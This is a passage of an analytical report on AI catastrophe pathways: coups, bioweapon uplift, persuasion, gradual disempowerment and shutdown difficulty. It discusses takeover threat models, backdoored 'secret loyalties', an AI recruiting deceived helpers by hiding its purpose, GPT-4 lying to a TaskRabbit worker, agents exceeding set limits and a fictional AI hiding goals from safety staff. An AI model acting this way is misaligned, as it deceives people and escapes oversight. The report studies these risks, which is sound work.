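| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

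Between those dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patched ones by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if nobody sent them another report. The comparison is rough because the November totals leave out duplicates and withdrawn findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic may also miss some patches. False alarms do not seem to be the main cause of the delay, since outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed.

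We can add this delay to the software model. If the defender finds all 100 flaws but fixes only 12, an attacker who makes the same effort can use the other 88, and the fall in the table's last two rows does not happen. Even the figure of 88 is a little optimistic, because a patch protects only the people who install it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but withholding them makes its claims harder to check. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm it hasn't altered the record.

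Organisations that fix their own code are much faster. Anthropic reported that its public model Claude Opus 4.7, through a tool for business customers, had helped to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. The figures for OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, are larger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026), its Codex Security tool had scanned 30,000 codebases since March, and OpenAI counted more than 500,000 findings as fixed. But software decided which findings counted as fixed, and many may have been minor, so the total is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is.

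Both companies now put more effort into repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches to users. OpenAI funds researchers who work with open-source maintainers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described how a coalition had spent two months dealing with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Researchers at the security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, had independently found both.

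Such overlaps seem fairly common. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If defenders often find the same flaws as each other, they probably find many of the same flaws as attackers too. That helps defenders if they patch quickly, but it also means attackers may already know about the flaws in the backlog.

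The figures show that AI can help people find and repair weak locks, in the sense used earlier, and that people are now the slowest part of the process. They are not evidence of how well a defending AI would cope with an attacker that keeps changing its methods.

### Copying a hostile AI's strategy

There is a more general argument that defenders' AIs could keep up with hostile ones. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers whether a group of humans could use an equivalent of any strategy that a hostile AI with similar resources could use to gain influence over the long-run future. The name comes from a proof about certain symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed way to win such a game, because the first player could use it instead.

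If the assumption holds and AIs that serve people control 99% of the world's resources, people should be able to keep about 99% of the influence. Karnofsky considers the similar idea that a balance of power between many AIs would protect people, and replies that it fails if the AIs on every side coordinate against humans. The two positions are compatible, because Christiano's argument works when most AIs really serve people and Karnofsky assumes that they don't. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain has far fewer AIs on its side than it thinks.

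Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail even if people start with most of the resources. It is easier to train an AI or design an institution to make money, which anyone can measure, than to protect everything people care about. Groups also find it easier to coordinate around simple goals. People have to stay alive while they work out what they want, whereas a hostile AI may not need to keep anyone alive. It could also gain influence by persuading people or by threatening to destroy things they value.

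Threats can work even when both sides are equally strong. Suppose people value a world they control at 100, a world the AI controls at 40 and death at 0, while the AI values its own control at 100 and everything else at 0. In a war, each side has a 25% chance of winning, and everybody dies in the remaining 50% of cases. War is worth 35 to the people and surrender is worth 40, so they should surrender. The AI gets 25 from war and nothing from surrendering, so it should fight even if people make the same threat.

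The researcher Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments. Christiano wants AIs that accept correction and follow their users' wishes, but users make mistakes, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes may lose to one without such limits. People may also be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that users could ask for something as general as influence that they control and can use later. Their AI would learn which resources matter from an even smarter AI that knew everything the hostile ones did. This would answer the objection if it worked, but it assumes people can already build a very capable AI that serves them.

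Copying a hostile AI's strategy also helps people keep influence more than it helps them stay alive. If the AI designs a pathogen, people who copy the design have a second pathogen and still need a treatment. The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore mainly a reason to expect people to keep control, and a much weaker reason to expect them to avoid mass death.

Not everyone with resources would use them to compete with a hostile AI, either. In his exchange with Wei Dai, Christiano said he was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an AI that didn't share their goals because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

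## What if some people help the AI or use it against others?

This report has so far mostly considered AI systems on one side and people on the other, but real conflicts rarely divide so neatly. The RAND team concluded that an AI would need human help to kill everyone. It might well get that help, because some people want power, hate their enemies, need money or don't know what they are helping with. A helper can supply the skill at handling opponents that the AI lacks, so an AI that could never outwit a general on its own may still be very useful to someone fighting that general.

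| Helper | Who deals with the opponents | How far the AI's weakness still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A leader who uses AI to seize power | The leader | A little, and more if the fighting drags on |
| An attacker who uses AI to kill many people | The attacker | Hardly at all, since the AI gives only technical help |
| A person whom an AI pays or deceives | The AI | Considerably, since the AI has to win cooperation without arousing suspicion |
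| A faction that knowingly allies with an AI | Mostly the faction | A little, for as long as the alliance lasts |

These cases expose another gap in the sceptical argument. Even if every catastrophe requires somebody to defeat alert opponents, as premise 3 claims, it doesn't follow that the AI has to do it. (People who merely come to depend on AI are a different case, because they aren't helping it against anyone.)

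### Coups that need hardly anyone

Nobody can seize a country alone. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to surround the parliament, police to arrest the opposition and officials to keep the ministries open. If enough of these people refuse, the attempt fails. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard, because a leader could give the same jobs to machines that always obey.

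People could use AI against others in at least three ways. A head of government or a military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train such a loyalty into a model, which then passes its security tests, is installed in military robots and stays inactive until ordered to act. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI far better at hacking, planning and weapons design than anything their rivals have. All three depend on AI that can do most of the work of soldiers and officials, so they are mainly future risks.

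A plot with fewer members is also easier to hide. If, for illustration, each member had a 2% chance of reporting it, a plot with 100 members would stay secret about 13% of the time, and one with ten members about 82% of the time.

If a political or military leader uses AI to stage a coup, the AI doesn't have to be good at outmanoeuvring opponents, because the leader can do that. Politicians and generals who get near the top have usually spent decades outmanoeuvring rivals, but they lack a large staff that will carry out illegal orders, and AI could fill that role. The AI's weakness against opponents who adapt would matter more if the coup turned into a long civil war, because insurgents could learn how the machines behave and exploit it.

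A successful coup isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here, since one person can still correct the AI. But the ruler could order AI to carry out a mass killing that human soldiers would have refused. The ruler could also lose control after replacing the army with AI. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, the ruler would have nobody left to send against it, and the human takeover could become an AI takeover without the AI having beaten anyone.

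Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to ban the use of their systems for coups, check models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also say governments should buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. An AI that refused illegal orders would partly replace soldiers who refuse them, but only if the leader giving them couldn't retrain it.

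### What soldiers expect each other to do

The best evidence on how much protection human refusals give comes from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which uses data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that Singh rejects two familiar ideas, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side and that it is a violent election won by the more popular side. Singh thinks that officers mostly want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Officers in Ghana told him that their own politics had little to do with which side they chose.

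On this account, coup plotters win by appearing to have already won. They seize television and radio stations because they need every officer to hear that they have won and to know that the other officers have heard it too. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) reproduces an interview in which Singh says that a tweet works badly for this because an officer who reads it doesn't know how many others have seen it.

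The Soviet coup of 1991 shows how much expectations about soldiers' loyalty can matter. According to Orbach's summary, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops wouldn't obey them, and they called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment. Commanders of a robot army would presumably not have doubted that it would obey them.

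AI could weaken this protection long before it replaced every soldier. Suppose a coup succeeds if at least 50 of an army's 100 units join it, and each commander wants to be on the winning side. Either all the commanders join or none do, depending on what they expect of one another. Now suppose 40 of the units are robots that obey the plotter. Only ten of the 60 human commanders have to join, and because they all know this, each has more reason to think the coup will succeed. With 50 robot units, the coup would succeed even if no human commander joined.

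Singh also found that coups by senior officers succeed more often than coups by junior ones. Australian Outlook, in a review of the book, describes this correlation as high. Singh's explanation is that generals can more easily convince others that the matter is settled. But generals also command more troops, so the pattern fits the battle theory as well. Either way, the people best placed to replace soldiers with AI are the ones whose coups already have the best odds. Those odds were never very long, since roughly half of all attempts in the 1970s succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

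Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it leaves out too much. Singh's data begin in 1950, and seven of the eight coups he studied in depth took place in Ghana. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that the soldiers would never follow the plotters while he was alive. In Japan in 1936, the rebels seemed to be gaining support until the emperor, whom officers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. People in these cases acted partly on conviction, which suggests that AI soldiers would remove more protection than Singh's theory implies, since they would also replace people who refuse orders they think are wrong.

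The failed coup in Turkey in 2016 is harder to interpret. The plotters took over a television station and announced their victory, much as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan then addressed the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast no longer decides whether a coup succeeds and that civilians matter more than Singh allows. Singh, whom On the Media interviewed after the coup, blames poor execution. The plotters didn't shut down CNN Türk, the channel that carried Erdoğan's message, and they had a newsreader read out an anonymous statement when a general should have appeared on camera. Henri Barkey told the Carnegie Endowment (2017) that there were too few soldiers on the streets and that many seemed not to know why they were there. All of these problems could have contributed. AI wouldn't have kept Erdoğan off the air,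 but it would help with some of the other problems, because machines can carry out orders without knowing the reason for them.

### Attackers who lack laboratory skill

An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible doesn't need an army, and may need to deceive only a few suppliers and neighbours. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, managed this for years. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop. Residents complained about the smell, but nobody worked out what had happened until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, which killed more than a dozen people. The anthrax harmed nobody, mainly because the cult had used a vaccine strain. Aum had money, determined members and enough cunning to avoid the police, but the anthrax attack failed because the cult didn't know enough biology, and AI might supply that knowledge.

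*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of whether AI gives novices practical laboratory skill. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions turned off. Without being taught any laboratory methods, participants had to work out how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together model the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each had come from.

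Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but this could also be chance (P = 0.059). It also got slightly further on average, and the share of people reaching a given stage was higher with AI for 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked.

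So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completion, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks, in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether there was a modest benefit or none.

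The participants' accounts help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique you can see. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice can't easily spot such mistakes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Better models could get the sequences right, and people with more practice using AI might ask better questions. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

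For the adversarial bound, it matters most that nobody was trying to stop the participants. They didn't have to buy anything suspicious or hide their work, and the DNA fragments they needed were already in the laboratory. Nearly all of them still failed. The difficulty of biology protects people, but it is a lock in the sense used earlier and becomes weaker as the tools improve. It is also imperfect, since five people overcame it in eight weeks using only the internet.

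The trial didn't test whether an AI could find people willing to make a weapon. The volunteers were paid by the hour in an approved study that they knew was safe. Someone who discovers that the aim is to kill thousands of people may stop, make a deliberate mistake or call the police, but a committed attacker may try much harder than a paid student.

### People who don't know what they are helping with

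An AI without a willing human partner would have to find and manage its own helpers. Premise 2 is strongest here because the AI must work out what people believe and avoid making them suspicious. How good is AI at influencing people?

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, people rated a political proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

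| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points more than the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for two days of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed.

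The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. In the essay that supplied premises 1 and 2, Ankit complained that language models don't anticipate how a recipient will react. These results suggest that a model can persuade people without being especially good at that. Even the slowed-down AI did as well as coached champions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is generally bad at dealing with people.

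The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity.

However, these listeners weren't opponents. Some disagreed with the proposal, but none was trying to catch the AI in a mistake or a lie, and nobody was warning them about the AI or arguing the other side. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. An AI that needed someone's help for a year would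 have to keep talking to them.

Getting people to give 21 pence to children is very different from getting them to help with a murder. The donors lost almost nothing and could feel good about themselves. Someone asked by an AI to help with serious harm would risk prison by agreeing, has moral reasons to refuse, and can think it over or ask a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their results might not apply even to a large donation or a vote. Averages are also a poor guide to whether an AI could recruit helpers, because it would need only the few people who are most willing.

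But the recruiter also has to find those few before somebody else reports the request. Suppose that the AI approaches people one at a time, and that each of them agrees with probability a, reports the AI with probability r, or simply ignores it. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is

a / (a + r)

If the AI openly asks for help with a mass killing, perhaps one person in 10,000 would agree and one in 100 would report it. Its chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is then about 1%, and doubling its persuasiveness would raise this only to about 2%. If it asks people to collect a parcel or rent a storage unit, perhaps 20% would agree and 0.1% would report it, so its chance of finding a helper first is over 99%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an AI would gain much more from hiding its purpose than from becoming more persuasive.

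Humans already recruit people without telling them the real purpose of the task. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said they thought it was a prank for a video show, and that the men who hired them had previously paid them for similar pranks on strangers. In a much milder case involving AI, during a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model, with some help from researchers, asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that keep bots off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

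Deceived helpers are less useful when something goes wrong, because they can't improvise towards a goal they don't know about. This may have been a problem for the confused soldiers in Turkey. Deceived helpers may also change sides once they understand what is happening. An AI could divide the work into many harmless-looking pieces and show each person only one, but it would then have to coordinate everyone and handle every unexpected question itself. The bound applies to some extent here, though investigators must first notice that the pieces belong together.

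### Allies who know what they are doing

A whole faction might knowingly side with an AI, perhaps because it is losing a war or thinks AI would govern better than its rivals. The faction would bring soldiers, territory, and leaders who understand the enemy. The scenario of a global war between supporters and opponents of AI rule, described earlier, is an extreme version of this.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests to argue that a small group can quickly win a great deal of power. He is answering the view that nobody can take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had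 about a thousand European soldiers, seized several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks better technology and strategy explain most of this, and that an AI with similar advantages might do the same. He warns that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

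The Spaniards were only a small part of the army that conquered Mexico. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated or feared the Aztecs fought beside them, and Kokotajlo has put the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. Cortés also relied on interpreters, above all an enslaved woman named Malintzin, to negotiate with allies and enemies. His helpers therefore supplied much of the skill in dealing with opponents.

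In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of Spaniards. He survived because Tlaxcala took him in, and he came back the next year with a much larger native army. By the time of the defeat the Aztecs had learned what he wanted, and without allies he would probably have been finished.

Disease also contributed greatly to the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in the autumn of 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor who had led the resistance. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, seems to have killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived. Two other sons then fought a civil war, and Pizarro captured the winner just after it ended. Neither Cortés nor Pizarro planned the epidemics or the civil war, so these events are not evidence of strategic skill, although an AI could spread a disease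 on purpose.

Kokotajlo replies that disease gave Afonso no such help. This is his best answer, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But Afonso also had local allies, he lost the port of Goa within months of first taking it, and holding a few ports is much easier than ruling a continent. Kokotajlo's three cases are also all successes, which leaves out failures like that of Pánfilo de Narváez. He led about 300 men, armed much like Cortés's, into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico.

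The sources should also be read with caution. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquerors' letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war and the native people as childlike. Men who wrote that way had good reason to exaggerate their own cleverness and play down what their allies did.

These points make Kokotajlo's cases weaker evidence that a small group can defeat a united opponent, but stronger evidence that it doesn't have to, since its opponents may be divided. So these points don't defend the adversarial bound. Singh's account of coups suggests why an alliance with the AI might grow quickly. Once people think the AI's side will win, even those who dislike it have a reason to join. The AI's weakness would matter mainly inside the alliance, where it would have to bargain with partners who could leave or switch it off.

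The Tlaxcalans used the Spanish to defeat an old enemy, and had no reason to think of themselves as helping to conquer Mexico for Spain. Spain gave them privileges that other native peoples didn't get, but they lived under Spanish rule for the next three centuries. A faction that used an AI to defeat its rivals could misjudge its ally in the same way, and would have less time to correct the mistake if the AI was improving quickly.

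## Can a catastrophe happen when nobody is fighting the AI?

The Tlaxcalans knew they were at war, but people could also lose control of their future while managers and officials make ordinary decisions about staff, software and budgets, with no enemy in mind. If that can happen, premise 3 is false.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a catastrophe might happen without anyone fighting the AI. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. The argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it does most jobs better or more cheaply than people. It doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do, or an AI that wants power.

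### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because people pressure them to, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is probably more important, and easy to miss because nobody has ever seen an economy or a government that could do without people.

A café has a reason to sell coffee people like because its customers have money, and most of them earn that money by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work, the wages stop and the money goes to whoever owns the AI. Companies then have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

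Companies would have good reasons to switch from human workers to AI. They can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions make human workers more expensive, but hardly apply to AI. Expectations can also speed up the switch. If students think that AI will soon do most accounting, fewer of them will study it, and companies that still want human accountants will find them harder to hire.

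Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and can give less attention to its citizens. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. People could lose this influence without anyone planning a coup, since a finance ministry might automate the police just to save money.

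The comparison with oil has limits, since Norway earns a lot from oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Pensioners also complicate the argument. They do little paid work, yet elected governments often treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, most of whom expect to grow old, and that the officials who count the votes are human. We don't know how long the right to vote would protect people in a country that no longer needed any of them to work.

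The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that killed all its followers would disappear too. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers and change faster than people learn to resist it. The best example in the paper is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists and users wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small, and people were still the ones who made Sydney famous.

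### How bad could it get?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer decide much. They might own shares or receive a basic income while AI systems run companies and write laws that politicians merely approve. In the more extreme one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and land because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

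The milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable, may already count as a loss of control, and so as a catastrophe in the sense used here. But some people wouldn't mind living that way, and it is very different from extinction. Getting from comfort to starvation takes a further step, and people would surely resist once they couldn't buy food. By then, though, they would have very little power left, because a strike wouldn't hurt their rulers and machines would do the policing.

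The warning signs might also come too late. In one of the paper's illustrations, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers would therefore have the least reason to object while they had the most bargaining power.

When one institution fails, another might make up for it. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem to the government. People would depend on it for their income, but it would no longer depend on them for taxes, so they would have to rely on it staying friendly. A basic income may still be a good idea, but it doesn't restore the bargaining power that people had as workers.

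Some people will certainly fight the handover. Unions will strike, and voters will elect politicians who promise to restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the people who resist to lose to those who don't, because companies and countries that hold back fall behind. But the winners are other people, who want lower costs or a stronger army, so the AI itself doesn't have to outwit the people who resist.

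### Drifting and collapsing

Paul Christiano described something similar in the first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, where the trouble comes from using AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure. Reported crimes are easier to count than actual crimes, and a company's profits are easier to measure than how much good it does its customers. At first, improving the measure also advances the real goal, so life improves. As AI gets better at raising the measure, it increasingly does so in ways that don't serve the goal. A police force might reduce complaints by hiding its failures and making it harder to complain, and companies might make money mainly by manipulating their customers.

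Christiano thinks people would feel that something was wrong but would find it hard to agree on what it was or how to fix it. This fits well with the later paper. Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop needing people, and Christiano explains how the official figures could keep improving while it happened. (The second half of his essay is about AI systems that seek influence and may eventually seize power, which is a takeover.)

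Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. In decisive risk, a sudden large event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In accumulative risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These harms include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and unemployment. Researchers usually discuss them as ethical issues, separately from extinction, and she thinks this separation is a mistake.

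Harms that look minor could greatly raise the risk of collapse. Suppose a society suffers one shock a year, shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and any shock larger than 7 causes collapse. The chance of collapse is then e^−7, or about 0.09% a year. If distrust and unemployment gradually halve what the society can withstand, to 3.5, the chance rises to about 3% a year, which is 33 times as high, even though the shocks are no worse.

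Some of the smaller harms do involve opponents, such as banks fighting hackers and fact-checkers fighting propagandists. But a collapse doesn't require anyone to win all of these contests, and the final shock could be a drought or a financial crisis unrelated to AI. The adversarial bound might make some of the harms smaller, but it doesn't limit their combined effect.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as one kind of danger, which is unintended, involves many agents and has no single defining event. It predicts that most of the protection will come from managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people can still meet their basic needs. The two ideas share a cause, but they give people different chances to react. In Kasirzadeh's version of accumulative risk, banks fail and the power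 goes out, so people know they are in trouble, even if it is too late. Under gradual disempowerment, people may get no such warning, because the banks and power stations may work better than ever.

### Two investment firms

In *Takeover Not Required*, Duncan Sabien explains why people would keep handing over decisions to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published the essay in 2025, but it expresses Sabien's own view and not necessarily the institute's. He argues that an AI wouldn't have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people would connect it to them long before it became dangerous. People want to use the best AI they can get for everything, so he thinks the first system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably already run a large part of the economy.

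He says that safety researchers used to argue about how tightly companies would seal off a powerful AI. In the end companies connected their models to the internet and let them run code, often with little supervision, because this was useful and profitable.

In Sabien's main example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to choose their trades. The first has a team check every recommendation and work out the reasons for it before the firm acts. The second does whatever its AI recommends. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more. Sabien thinks the same will happen wherever AI becomes better than the people who check it, so anyone who insists on understanding its decisions will lose to someone who doesn't.

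He assumes that the AI in the example is reliable, which settles the answer in advance. Real trading firms have reasons to be careful. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital made unintended trades that lost the firm over $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue within days and soon lost its independence.

But competition could still favour the careless firm for a long time. Suppose the careful firm earns $1,000 a day and the careless one earns $10,000, but the careless one also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing $20 million. After accounting for that risk, the careless firm loses an average of $10,000 a day, so the careful firm is the better business. But the careless firm has a 78% chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without a disaster. An investor who compares the two firms after a year will most likely move their money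 to the careless one, and the careful firm may close before a disaster shows that it was the better business.

### Could people just turn it off?

Sabien argues that shutting down something everyone uses is physically possible but politically almost impossible. This is his reply to the common objection that we could shut the AI down if we had to. He asks the reader to imagine that researchers discover a threat to humanity that can be averted only by turning off the internet for three days. Someone would have to persuade the leaders of rival parties and countries to believe the same experts and act at the same time. He expects some of them to call the threat a hoax.

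Sabien's historical example is the death of Thomas Edison in 1931. The American government briefly considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover settled for asking people to dim their lights for a minute. Sabien admits that a tribute isn't an emergency, but he points out that the government gave up the idea even though it needed neither foreign help nor public belief in a disputed danger.

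More recent history is less discouraging. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, shops and borders for billions of people within a few weeks, a far greater burden than two minutes without electricity. Many governments have also shut down the internet in parts of their countries, often to stop protests. So people can accept enormous disruption, and states know how to cut off a network. However, in 2020 hospitals were already filling up in Italy and New York, and each country could protect itself to some extent by acting alone. A government that turned off its AI to prevent a disaster would be asking people to make sacrifices before they saw any deaths, and would gain little if other countries left theirs on.

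Sabien's stronger point is that withdrawing AI does more harm every year. He imagines a hospital that used to save one hundred lives a week and saves two hundred with AI. The improvement looked like a miracle when the hospital installed the AI, but if it later proposed removing the AI, nobody would call this a return to normal, because a hundred more patients would die each week. By the time people had good evidence of danger, the harm from acting on it might have grown by more than the evidence had improved. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents got past the limits it had set, but a company can pause training without withdrawing care from patients.

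The hospital could make withdrawing the AI less disruptive by training enough staff to work without it and practising regularly, as it already tests its backup generators. This would cost money every year and seem pointless until the hospital needed it, so hospitals under financial pressure will probably do too little of it unless somebody requires it. But this is a much smaller task than persuading the world to turn off the internet, and the essay doesn't discuss it.

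### Research inside AI companies

AI research is probably the clearest case of important work that AI can do without beating anyone. Experiments don't adapt to defeat the researcher. An AI company's managers, employees and investors all want the work to succeed. Rival companies mostly compete by doing the same research faster, which doesn't make the problems any harder.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used Claude models to rate Claude's work, and it has a commercial interest in showing how capable its product is. The increase would still be real if the ratings were equally generous in both months, but some of it might not be if they became more generous as the models changed.

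Even at face value, 26% doesn't mean research has become much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The people doing the remaining work would limit the overall speed, which would frustrate a company in a race but give everyone else more time to notice problems. Most of the acceleration, and most of the loss of human oversight, would therefore come near the end, after the company had got used to the benefits.

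Automated research isn't itself a catastrophe, but it could affect the adversarial bound in two ways. It could shorten the time governments have to adapt to each new generation of AI. It could also remove the weakness that the bound depends on, because an AI that was poor at negotiation could still write the software for the kind of training Ankit proposed, and so help build a successor that was good at handling opponents.

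Research becomes contested if the AI has goals the company would reject and has to hide them from a safety team, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. But nobody would be looking for a plot if the company trained a more capable model in the usual way and its goals turned out slightly wrong.

### Time to react

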